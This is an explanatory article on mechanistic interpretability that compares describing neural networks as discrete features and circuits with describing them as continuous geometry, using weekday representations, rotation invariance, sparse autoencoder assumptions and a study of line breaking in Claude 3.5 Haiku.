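# Discrete Features and Continuous Geometry: Rival or Complementary Explanations of Neural Networks

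## What are the two ways of describing a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, until the outputs are good, so nobody designs the steps the program follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps.

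Researchers describe what they find inside neural networks in two ways. In the first, a network contains many separate features, each standing for something like "this text is in French", and connections join the features into circuits that carry out tasks. In the second, every input has a position in a continuous space, and researchers focus on the shape these positions form, such as a circle for the months of the year or a curved sheet for colours. Researchers have made real findings with both, sometimes about the same network, and it is often unclear whether two researchers who use different descriptions actually disagree.

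### Activations and activation space

A layer consists of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation for that input. If a layer has two neurons that output 3 and 1 for some photograph, its activation is (3, 1), a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A layer with d neurons needs d axes, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting d-dimensional space activation space. A direction is any way of pointing from the origin, along an axis or between axes, so (3, 1) lies in a direction that mixes three parts of the first neuron with one part of the second.

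### Features, superposition and circuits

The feature tradition grew out of work on image models, where some individual neurons had a plain meaning. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they found neurons that respond to curves in every vision model they had explored in detail. Olah and colleagues set out the approach's research programme in *Zoom In* the same year. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

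Why directions, if the examples were neurons? Part of the reason came from word embeddings, systems that assign each word a vector. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general idea as the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has a direction w in activation space, and an activation a is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength x:

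a ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

This hypothesis contains more than one claim. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim that every represented concept lies along a single line, but not the claim that an activation is a sparse sum, meaning a sum with few terms at a time. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 wording had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that they add up and a stronger feature is a scaled-up copy of a weaker one. Olah thinks the second idea, which a circular feature can satisfy, matters far more.

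A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. In their example, red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Some colours then become indistinguishable. A dark red, made of one third of full red alone, has the same position, (1/3, 0), as a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, this ambiguity disappears because the salmon pink cannot occur. Storing extra features in this way is called superposition, and it depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

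Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

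Researchers don't know in advance which features a real network has, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the gap between the activation and the sum, and the number of directions used. By mid-2024, Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude, the language model under study, could answer questions about small coffee shops there. Olah took this as a sign that the full list of features must be at least a hundred times longer.

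A circuit is a set of connected units or features that together perform a task. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, features that detect straight lines feed into features that detect curves. Many of the circuits described in *Zoom In* have fewer than a dozen features.

### Distances, subspaces and manifolds

The geometric tradition is older and comes from psychology. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe how psychologists have long inferred the layout of mental representations from people's behaviour, an approach neuroscientists later extended to brain recordings. The approach is based on the distance between two activations. For example, activations at the points (3, 1) and (0, 5) are 5 apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. Measuring this distance for every pair in a set of inputs gives a table, in which two faces might have a small entry and a face and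 a house a large one. Researchers can use such tables to compare a brain with a computer model without first matching individual neurons to units in the model. *The topology of representational geometry* credits the psychologists Shepard and Chipman with the idea of comparing two systems through their internal similarities.

Neuroscientists also had practical reasons to stop studying one neuron at a time. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) explains that new instruments could record large populations, and that single neurons in complex tasks often responded to several variables at once, so there was no simple way to describe what each neuron did.

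A subspace is a flat part of activation space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, which may bend. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives a small example with two neurons that respond to the angle of an edge in an image. Each neuron's tuning curve, a graph of its response against the angle, is a wave, and one wave is a quarter-cycle behind the other. As the edge rotates, the activation moves around a circle. The angle alone determines its position, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold, although it takes a two-dimensional subspace to contain it. Real data are rarely this clean. Chung and Abbott point out that what neuroscientists call manifolds are often noisy clouds of points, from which they infer a smooth surface.

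Researchers have now found curved shapes of this sort in many artificial networks. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists surfaces for colour in image models, a complex manifold for the tree of life in a genomic model, and curves in language models for years of history and for the position of a character in a line of text. Researchers have described the character-position mechanism both in terms of discrete features and in terms of continuous geometry.

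### The days of the week, described twice

Suppose a language model has one feature for each day of the week, and each feature has its own direction. If the seven directions are perpendicular, they need seven dimensions. If each direction also has length 1, every pair of days is √2 apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

Suppose instead that the days sit in calendar order, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, which needs only two dimensions. The distance between days k steps apart is 2·sin(πk/7), and because the week wraps around, no two days are more than three steps apart.

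| Steps between days | Distance, perpendicular directions | Distance, points on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.95 |

These two claims conflict. Monday and Tuesday cannot be both 1.41 and 0.87 apart in the same layer. Rescaling does not help, because the longest distance between two days is 2.25 times the shortest on the circle, while all the distances are equal in the perpendicular arrangement. Anyone with access to a model's activations can test the claims. Engels and colleagues examined the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found a plane in which the days lie in order around a circle. They found it by grouping an SAE's directions by similarity, so they used a tool built on discrete features to find a curved arrangement.

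The circle rules out seven perpendicular features, but not seven features whose directions point around the circle, about 51 degrees apart. If one is active at a time, the activations are exactly the seven points on the circle, with the distances in the right-hand column. A later layer can still tell the days apart. Monday's activation has an overlap (dot product) of 1 with Monday's direction, 0.62 with Sunday's and Tuesday's, and less than zero with the others. If the layer subtracts 0.7 from each overlap and sets negative results to zero, only Monday is left. The arrangement fails if two days are active together. For example, Monday plus Wednesday gives a point in Tuesday's direction, with strength 1.25.

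Training can place the days of the week in a plane even though a large model has room for seven perpendicular directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation for small networks. When features tend to occur together, overlap between them can help, because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas" and adds to its reconstruction. The usual account of superposition treats this overlap as noise. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress twelve features with a cyclic pattern of correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposed pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular and the circle vanished. The months of the year behave similarly in a network that compresses lists of words from Wikipedia text, where January appears more often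 with February and December than with August.

So the seven-feature description and the circle can match at the seven weekday points but may still differ about what lies between them. If the network has a continuous ring, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something, and Olah proposed midnight on Tuesday as the natural test. In Anthropic's terms, such a ring would be an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, whereas the weekday names alone require seven.

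Newer evidence favours describing the weekdays as seven discrete features rather than a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues at first found only clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them, but prompts such as "very late on Monday" did shift Mistral's activations towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with controls, mainly in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. They also pushed the activation halfway to the next day while the model predicted the hour of an event, such as a train, and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one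 to two hours, which shows that the model does represent the time of day, but outside the ring of weekdays.

Uncertainty about the day does not fill the gaps either. Sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than across to the other day. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the shift that the context gave to all seven days alike. They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This seems right for weekdays, but it should not be generalized far without further tests. One would most expect gaps in a concept with only seven values, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

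### What a dispute between them may be about

Researchers who say that networks consist of features may disagree with those who say they consist of manifolds about what the activations are like. For example, they might differ on whether the days of the week are represented as perpendicular directions or as points on a circle, and whether any activations lie in the gaps between the days. Measurement can settle these disagreements, at least in principle.

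The two descriptions can match on every activation and still differ on which units really exist in the network. For example, the days of the week could be seven features arranged in a circle, or one two-dimensional feature with seven values. Engels and colleagues count a multi-dimensional feature as genuine if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. They acknowledge that this criterion is purely statistical and in practice a matter of degree. Prieto and colleagues instead distinguish features that code the presence of something, such as a word, from features that code a value, such as a city's longitude. Under their test, a shape that follows from which inputs occur together suggests presence features in superposition. A shape that appears without such correlations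 suggests values that the network needs for its computation.

The word "feature" is ambiguous, which makes this kind of dispute harder to follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that it can mean either a component inside the network (the vehicle) or the property of the input that the component represents (the content). Everyone can agree that Tuesday is a separate content without agreeing on whether its vehicle is a separate part of the network. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that every unit in a network could have a clear meaning even if the network did not store those units as linear directions, so questions about a network's units are separate from questions about their format.

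Researchers can also differ on method, including where to look first. Goodfire urges new tools that follow the curved shapes, yet calls SAEs valuable for breaking a model into features at scale and without human labels. A laboratory that starts with an SAE and one that starts with a plot of distances may agree on all the facts but expect different methods to produce useful results soonest.

### Rival and complementary explanations

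Two explanations are rivals if accepting one gives a reason to reject the other. They are complementary if both can be true and each explains something the other doesn't. A less interesting possibility is that both are true because they are the same explanation in different notation.

Two descriptions of how a network represents the weekdays are rivals if one puts the days in perpendicular directions and the other puts them on a circle. They are also rivals if one describes a continuous ring and the other describes seven isolated states. A list of seven directions spaced around a circle and a table of the distances between seven points look more like two notations, since the directions determine the distances. It is harder to show that two descriptions are complementary. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the study of populations of neurons complementary to the study of single neurons. This is appealing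 because a researcher can use a list of features to find which connection responds to Tuesday, and the distances to find which days the network could easily confuse. But if the researcher can calculate the confusions from the list, it is not clear that the distances add an explanation rather than a convenient way to read the one the list already gives.

Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty in other fields where two sets of categories compete to describe one thing. For neural networks, the question is whether discrete features and continuous geometry are rival explanations, complementary ones, or the same explanation in different terms, and whether the answer depends on the network and the task.

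## Can one description be translated into the other without loss?

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a one-way relation between neurons' tuning curves and the geometry of a representation. If we know how every neuron in a layer responds to a set of inputs, we can calculate the distances between the layer's responses to those inputs. But many different sets of responses give the same distances, so a researcher who has only the distances cannot tell what any single neuron does.

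Rotating all the activations together around the origin changes each neuron's responses but not the distances between activations. The responses change because they are the activations' coordinates along that neuron's axis. To see why the distances stay the same, let X be a table of activations with one row per input, and let Q be a rotation matrix, so QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix. The dot products between the rows are XXᵀ before the rotation and XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ after it. Distances depend only on these dot products, so they don't change either.

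In the earlier example, the responses of two neurons trace out a circle as an edge turns, with one wave a quarter-cycle behind the other. Rotating the circle by 45 degrees changes both neurons' preferred edge angles but leaves the circle unchanged. Three neurons can also produce the same distances between responses as the original two, if their waves are a third of a cycle apart and each is 0.82 times as tall.

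According to Kriegeskorte and Wei, the distances still determine how much information the neurons carry about the input and how well an ideal observer of the whole population would do on a range of perceptual tasks.

### Two networks with the same distances

Suppose Network 1 gives inputs A and B the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Network 2 gives them the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

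| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activation for B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance from A to B | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| A after the ReLU | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B after the ReLU | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| Distance after the ReLU | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The ReLU changes nothing in Network 1 but halves the distance in Network 2. Comparing the two layers by their distances before the ReLU would miss this difference, because two layers can have the same geometry and still be followed by different computations.

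The rotation causes trouble because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If the next step were only a weighted sum, the rotation would be harmless. A later neuron in Network 1 with weights (1, 0) would output 1 for A and 0 for B, and a neuron in Network 2 with weights (0.71, 0.71) would give the same outputs. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the general point that when the next layer can undo any rotation, a single neuron carries no significant information of its own.

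Similar representations do guarantee similar function in one sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity through the task of reconstructing the input, and shows that two layers that are similar by this strict definition are similar for every task derived from the input. This doesn't contradict the two-network example, because it concerns what one could compute from a layer, whereas the ReLU is what the network does compute. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction between information in a usable format and information that a system uses. Researchers usually count information as usable if a weighted sum can extract it, and by that test the information in Networks 1 and 2 is equally usable.

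### Whether a network's axes matter

How much a table of distances leaves out therefore depends on whether the layer's axes have a special status. Researchers call the axes privileged if they have a status that a random rotation would destroy.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain both kinds of layer. Their multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks apply a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to each neuron separately, so those neurons' axes are privileged. The blocks pass results to each other through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each block adds its output. The residual stream's axes look arbitrary. As *ARO* (2026) explains, rotating the whole stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged if every matrix connected to it is rotated in the same way.

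Training can still favour some axes over others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) names two possible causes. One is the normalisation step, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. The other is Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so behaves differently if someone rotates the space.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested directly whether the axes matter, using image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks matched each other better in their own axes than in rotated ones, and the match got steadily worse as the rotation grew. Earlier, *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) had found that a rotation or reflection accounted well for the differences between networks trained separately on the same data. That result suggested that the axes hardly mattered, but a good fit after rotation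 doesn't show that the original axes were random.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to the residual streams of twelve small language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They used some of their sentences to pair each unit in one model with its best-correlated unit in another, then measured each pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. Since rotation preserves every distance between activations, any drop in correlation must come from the change of axes.

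The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the drop occurred in all twelve comparisons. When de Varda and colleagues matched the models' units to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, the correlations fell by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, though they started very low, at 0.065 and 0.071. Individual units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, better than random directions did. But the best rotation the researchers found beat the original axes in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. They call the axes "partially canonical".

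Most of this preference for certain axes seems to be learned. In Pythia, a family of small open language models, the gap between original and rotated axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suspect that residual-stream coordinates inherit some of their tuning from MLP neurons, partly because of the Adam optimizer, but did not test this. For residual streams, a table of distances therefore loses some information about individual units, though by this measure not very much. The loss is probably larger for vision. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes there come much closer to the best rotation, both in artificial networks and in the brain.

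Studying neurons one at a time can hide structure that they form together. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntactic and semantic processing in language models occupy separate subspaces, even though the same units take part in both. One can test for such a separation by disrupting each process in turn and checking whether the other is spared. A complete record of every neuron's responses contains these subspaces, so in principle nothing is lost. But a researcher who looked at each neuron's tuning curve in turn could easily conclude that the two processes were inseparable.

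### From distances to neighbours

Researchers often discard the axes and keep only a table of distances, which lets them compare a brain with a model without matching neurons to units. Neuroscientists call this table a representational dissimilarity matrix, and they can correlate the brain's matrix with the model's.

We can also discard most of the distances. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) starts from a graph that records only which inputs are neighbours, meaning closer together than some cutoff. This graph captures the representation's topology, or how its points are connected. With a cutoff of 1, the circle of weekdays becomes a ring in which each day is linked to the days before and after it. The perpendicular arrangement has no links, since every pair of days is 1.41 apart. Even this crude summary distinguishes the two arrangements,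 but it can't distinguish a perfect circle from a slightly squashed one.

Lin and Kriegeskorte argue for discarding some information about distances because the extremes of the scale are often uninformative. Very small distances may be mostly measurement noise. Very large ones may vary from one brain to another without consequence, because once two inputs are perfectly distinguishable, moving them further apart doesn't make them more so. A hard cutoff discards too much, so they use two limits, l and u. Distances below l become 0, distances above u become 1, and a distance d in between becomes (d − l)/(u − l). With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, weekdays one step apart get a value of 0.37, and all other pairs get 1.

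They tested these summaries by trying to match a brain region in one person to the same region in others, and a network layer to the same layer in copies trained from different random starts. Summaries that emphasised topology were robust to noise and individual differences, and still distinguished regions and layers. This makes them useful for recognising a layer but not necessarily for explaining one, because neither the step from responses to distances nor the step from distances to neighbours can be reversed.

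### From a list of features to distances

A list of features can keep all of the geometry or none of it, depending on what the list contains. Labels alone, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", contain no distances. Adding the strength of each feature for each input is not enough either. Suppose the weekdays are seven features whose directions point around a circle. Monday's strengths are a 1 followed by six zeros, and Tuesday's are a 0, a 1 and five zeros. The strengths for any two days are 1.41 apart, the same as if the seven directions were perpendicular, however they are actually arranged.

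Calculating distances also requires the angles between the features' directions, which the vectors supply. The squared distance between Monday and Tuesday is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.76, where 0.62 is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The square root is 0.87, which is the correct distance. A sparse autoencoder provides both vectors and strengths, so one can calculate distances from them. These distances are inexact because the autoencoder only approximates each activation. If no activation is off by more than e, no distance is off by more than 2e.

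Rotation does much less damage to features than to neurons. When the whole space rotates, the feature directions rotate with it, while the feature strengths and the angles between directions stay the same. But the list of features loses its connection to a particular network. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on one copy of Pythia-70m and applied them to other copies that had started from different random weights, where the SAEs reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, they did almost as well as on the original copy.

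McCann, an independent researcher, also reports that these rotations look randomly drawn, which seems to conflict with the partly meaningful axes that de Varda and colleagues found. Part of McCann's evidence is how far each rotation is from no rotation at all. This evidence is weak because reordering the neurons can produce the same distance while leaving every tuning curve intact. But the rotations also passed a second statistical test, so they may well be close to random. Both findings could be right, since the preference for certain axes is slight in models like these.

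Translating distances back into features is harder. A complete table of distances is enough to rebuild the cloud of activations, apart from its position and orientation, and one could train an SAE on the result. But the cloud doesn't determine how to split each point into features. In the three-colour example, a dark red and a salmon pink had the same position, and only an assumption about how many colours can occur together could separate them. Some philosophers of science call two theories equivalent only if each can be translated into the other, and here only the translation from features to distances works without an extra assumption.

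### The geometry built into each sparse autoencoder

An SAE fills this gap with assumptions, which differ between types of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies these assumptions by working out the region of activation space where each feature can be active. For a feature to respond to one concept and nothing else, the activations for that concept must fill a region of this shape.

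The three standard types of SAE first compute a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus a constant, for each feature. They differ in what they do with these sums. Hindupur and colleagues added a fourth type, SpaDE, which instead measures the activation's distance from a learned point, or prototype, for each feature. It converts these distances into strengths that add up to 1, many of which can be zero.

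| SAE type | When a feature is active | Concepts that one feature can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its sum is above zero | Concepts on one side of a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | Its sum is above a threshold | Concepts on one side of a flat boundary |
| TopK | Its sum is among the k largest | Concepts that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Its prototype is close, compared with the others | Concepts separated by distance |

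In the circle of weekdays, sentences that leave the day uncertain move the activation towards the centre. No single ReLU or JumpReLU feature in that plane can be active near the centre and inactive at all seven days, because its boundary is a straight line and no straight line has the centre on one side and every day on the other. A SpaDE prototype at the centre could have this activation pattern because it doesn't need a flat boundary.

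Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test with clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the origin from the others, but not the clusters near the origin. They scored how well each SAE's best features identified a cluster, with 1 for a feature active on all of the cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK was mediocre on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

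A second test used clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features for every input, and it reconstructed a cluster well only when that number exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. A TopK SAE set up for the low-dimensional clusters therefore reconstructed the high-dimensional ones poorly. The other types of SAE could activate more features for the clusters that needed them.

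These clusters had exactly the properties that SpaDE was built to handle, so the tests show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they do. There is also some evidence from real activations in the image model DINOv2, where SpaDE's best features matched object classes such as "gas pump" more cleanly than the best features of the other SAE types. But Hindupur and colleagues don't claim SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose. It can divide a concept too finely, and it makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points.

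Two SAEs can approximate the same activations about equally well and still produce different lists of features, because each is designed to find concepts arranged in a different way. The feature vectors and their strengths preserve the geometry, but the division into features depends partly on the choice of SAE.

### One function with many geometries

Features and distances both describe activations, but what the same activations do can vary with the weights that come next. Very different activations can therefore have the same effect. For example, multiplying the first neuron's output in Network 1 by 10 moves A to (10, 0), leaves B at (0, 1), and increases the distance between them from 1.41 to 10.05. If the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by 10, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) generalises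 this to any invertible linear change that the next layer can undo. Such changes can alter distances and angles, which rotations preserve.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom this leaves in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, where every perfect solution to a task can be described exactly. In one task, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. Items close together in the hierarchy need not be close together in the hidden layer. To show this, they chose a perfect solution in which the items' activations formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers and compute different functions, because their second layers of weights can differ.

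They got a similar result with a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped the activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, and the predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the mathematics to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They identified three ways to change the activations without changing the function at all:

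- add neurons whose effects on the output cancel or are zero
- duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weight between the copies
- scale a neuron up and its outgoing weight down

Their example is XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They built networks that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated geometries, and others that computed different functions but had highly correlated geometries. The more neurons a network has, the more its geometry can vary without changing its function. In a wide enough ReLU network, the function no longer affects the highest and lowest similarity the geometry can have to a reference, such as a brain recording.

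This undermines the popular explanation that separately trained networks end up alike because hard tasks have few solutions. De Varda and colleagues mention it as one reason similar tuning might recur across models. Theiss and colleagues reply that if networks get larger as tasks get harder, the number of ways to implement a solution need not shrink. In that case, something besides the task has to limit which solutions the networks reach.

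Keeping weights and activations small could tie a network's geometry to its function. Braun and colleagues showed that a linear network with the smallest possible hidden activations and outgoing weights has a unique table of similarities, which reflects the task. These solutions also best withstand random noise in the weights. Withstanding noise in the inputs and performing well on new data do not require this table, since networks whose similarity table is shaped like an elephant can do both. Theiss and colleagues found that in nonlinear networks, under certain conditions, the smallest weights that implement a function also lead to a single geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

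Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a geometry as arbitrary as the elephant. The digit network's geometry reflected its task before Braun and colleagues altered it, and they point out that ordinary training often favours economical solutions. This gives good reason to expect the geometry of trained networks to be informative, but neither group established how closely large language models meet the conditions. Some variation in geometry may be harmless anyway. Chung and Abbott describe a trade-off between the width of each object's group of activations and its number of dimensions, so wide groups with few dimensions can be as easy to separate as narrow groups with many.

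Feature lists can be manipulated in the same way. If someone adds a neuron that responds to French text and gives it no outgoing weight, the distances between French and English inputs will grow, and an SAE trained on that layer may well find a "French" feature that has no effect on the output. A researcher who traces circuits can discover the mistake by checking the outgoing weights, which are all zero, but a table of distances doesn't include those weights.

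## What did researchers find when they described one mechanism both ways?

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism that determines when Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line in text with a fixed line width. They explained it in two ways, as a circuit of features and as a series of operations on curves.

### The line-breaking task

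Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict where each line ends. People can do this by eye, but a model receives text as a list of integers. Each integer stands for a token, which is a word or part of a word, but doesn't encode the token's length in characters.

In the study's main example, lines can have at most 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would make the line 51 characters long, so the word belongs on a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. The model has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, subtract to find the remaining space, and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't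 produced yet.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped varied prose to fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary within the width. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Line breaking as a circuit of features

The researchers started with a list of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features excite or inhibit each other on a particular prompt. For the aluminum example, the graph has three stages:

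- Features for the lengths of individual tokens activate features for the number of characters on the current line and features for the width of earlier lines.
- The count and width features together activate features for the number of characters remaining.
- The features for characters remaining combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature for words that would overrun the line, which makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

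Haiku also has features that suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

At the word "called", two count features were active, one that responds at about 35 to 55 characters and another that responds at about 45 to 65. To find the rest, the researchers averaged each feature's activity at every count and found ten features with smooth, overlapping tuning curves. Features for later positions respond to wider ranges, so the count gets less precise further along the line. The arrangement resembles that of place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

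### Line breaking as operations on curves

At most counts, two neighbouring features were active, one fading as the other grew. This suggested that the features were sampling a continuous curve. To look for it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations early in the network at each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions.

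The ten features can rebuild this curve almost exactly, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten directions are enough for 150 positions because the strengths of the two or three active features show where a position lies between them.

Character counts are whole numbers, so researchers can't test for a position between 42 and 43 the way they tested for one between Tuesday and Wednesday. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the count from Haiku's activations. The probes were typically off by five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap heavily rather than being isolated states like the weekdays.

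The next step compares the character count with the line width. In a transformer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, then gives most weight to the earlier tokens whose results have the largest dot product with the current token's. In line breaking, the current token's activation represents the character count, and the previous newline's activation represents the width of the line it ended, each along its own curve.

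Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-matched pairs had a similarity of almost 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. These heads therefore attend to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

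A circle shows why this works at any width. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees. The dot product between a count and a width is then

cos(2i + 10° − 2k)

This is largest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whether the line holds 50 characters or 120. If counts and widths lay along a single straight line, their dot product would keep rising as the count grew and would not peak near the boundary.

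One such head leaves some distances ambiguous. In the circle example, 2 and 8 characters remaining give the same dot product because both are three away from the peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads had a similar problem with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. The output of the first head the researchers found wasn't curved enough, so they correctly predicted that there would be others.

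The last step compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the network, the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so they can be pictured as the axes of a graph, with characters remaining on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical. Words that are too long lie above the diagonal, and words that fit lie on or below it, so a flat boundary can separate "break" from "do not break". Gurnee and colleagues took such a boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the error comes from uncertainty in Haiku's prediction of the next word.

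Counting the characters was the most complicated step. Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention heads because these affected the count four times as much as the MLP blocks. Five heads in the first layer matter most. Each attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, which gives a rough measure of how many tokens the line contains. In effect, the heads multiply this by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch away from the newline at different points, so their sum is curved. Heads in the second layer then sharpen the estimate.

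### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar directions, counts further apart have directions with negative dot products, and counts further apart still have positive ones again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing, and the corresponding bends in the curve ripples.

The researchers explain the ripples as a compromise. Placing 150 counts along a straight line would either crowd neighbouring counts together or make the activations for high counts enormous. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions and make a small counting error as serious as a large one. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others, but this also needs many dimensions. The best approximation in only a few dimensions has ripples.

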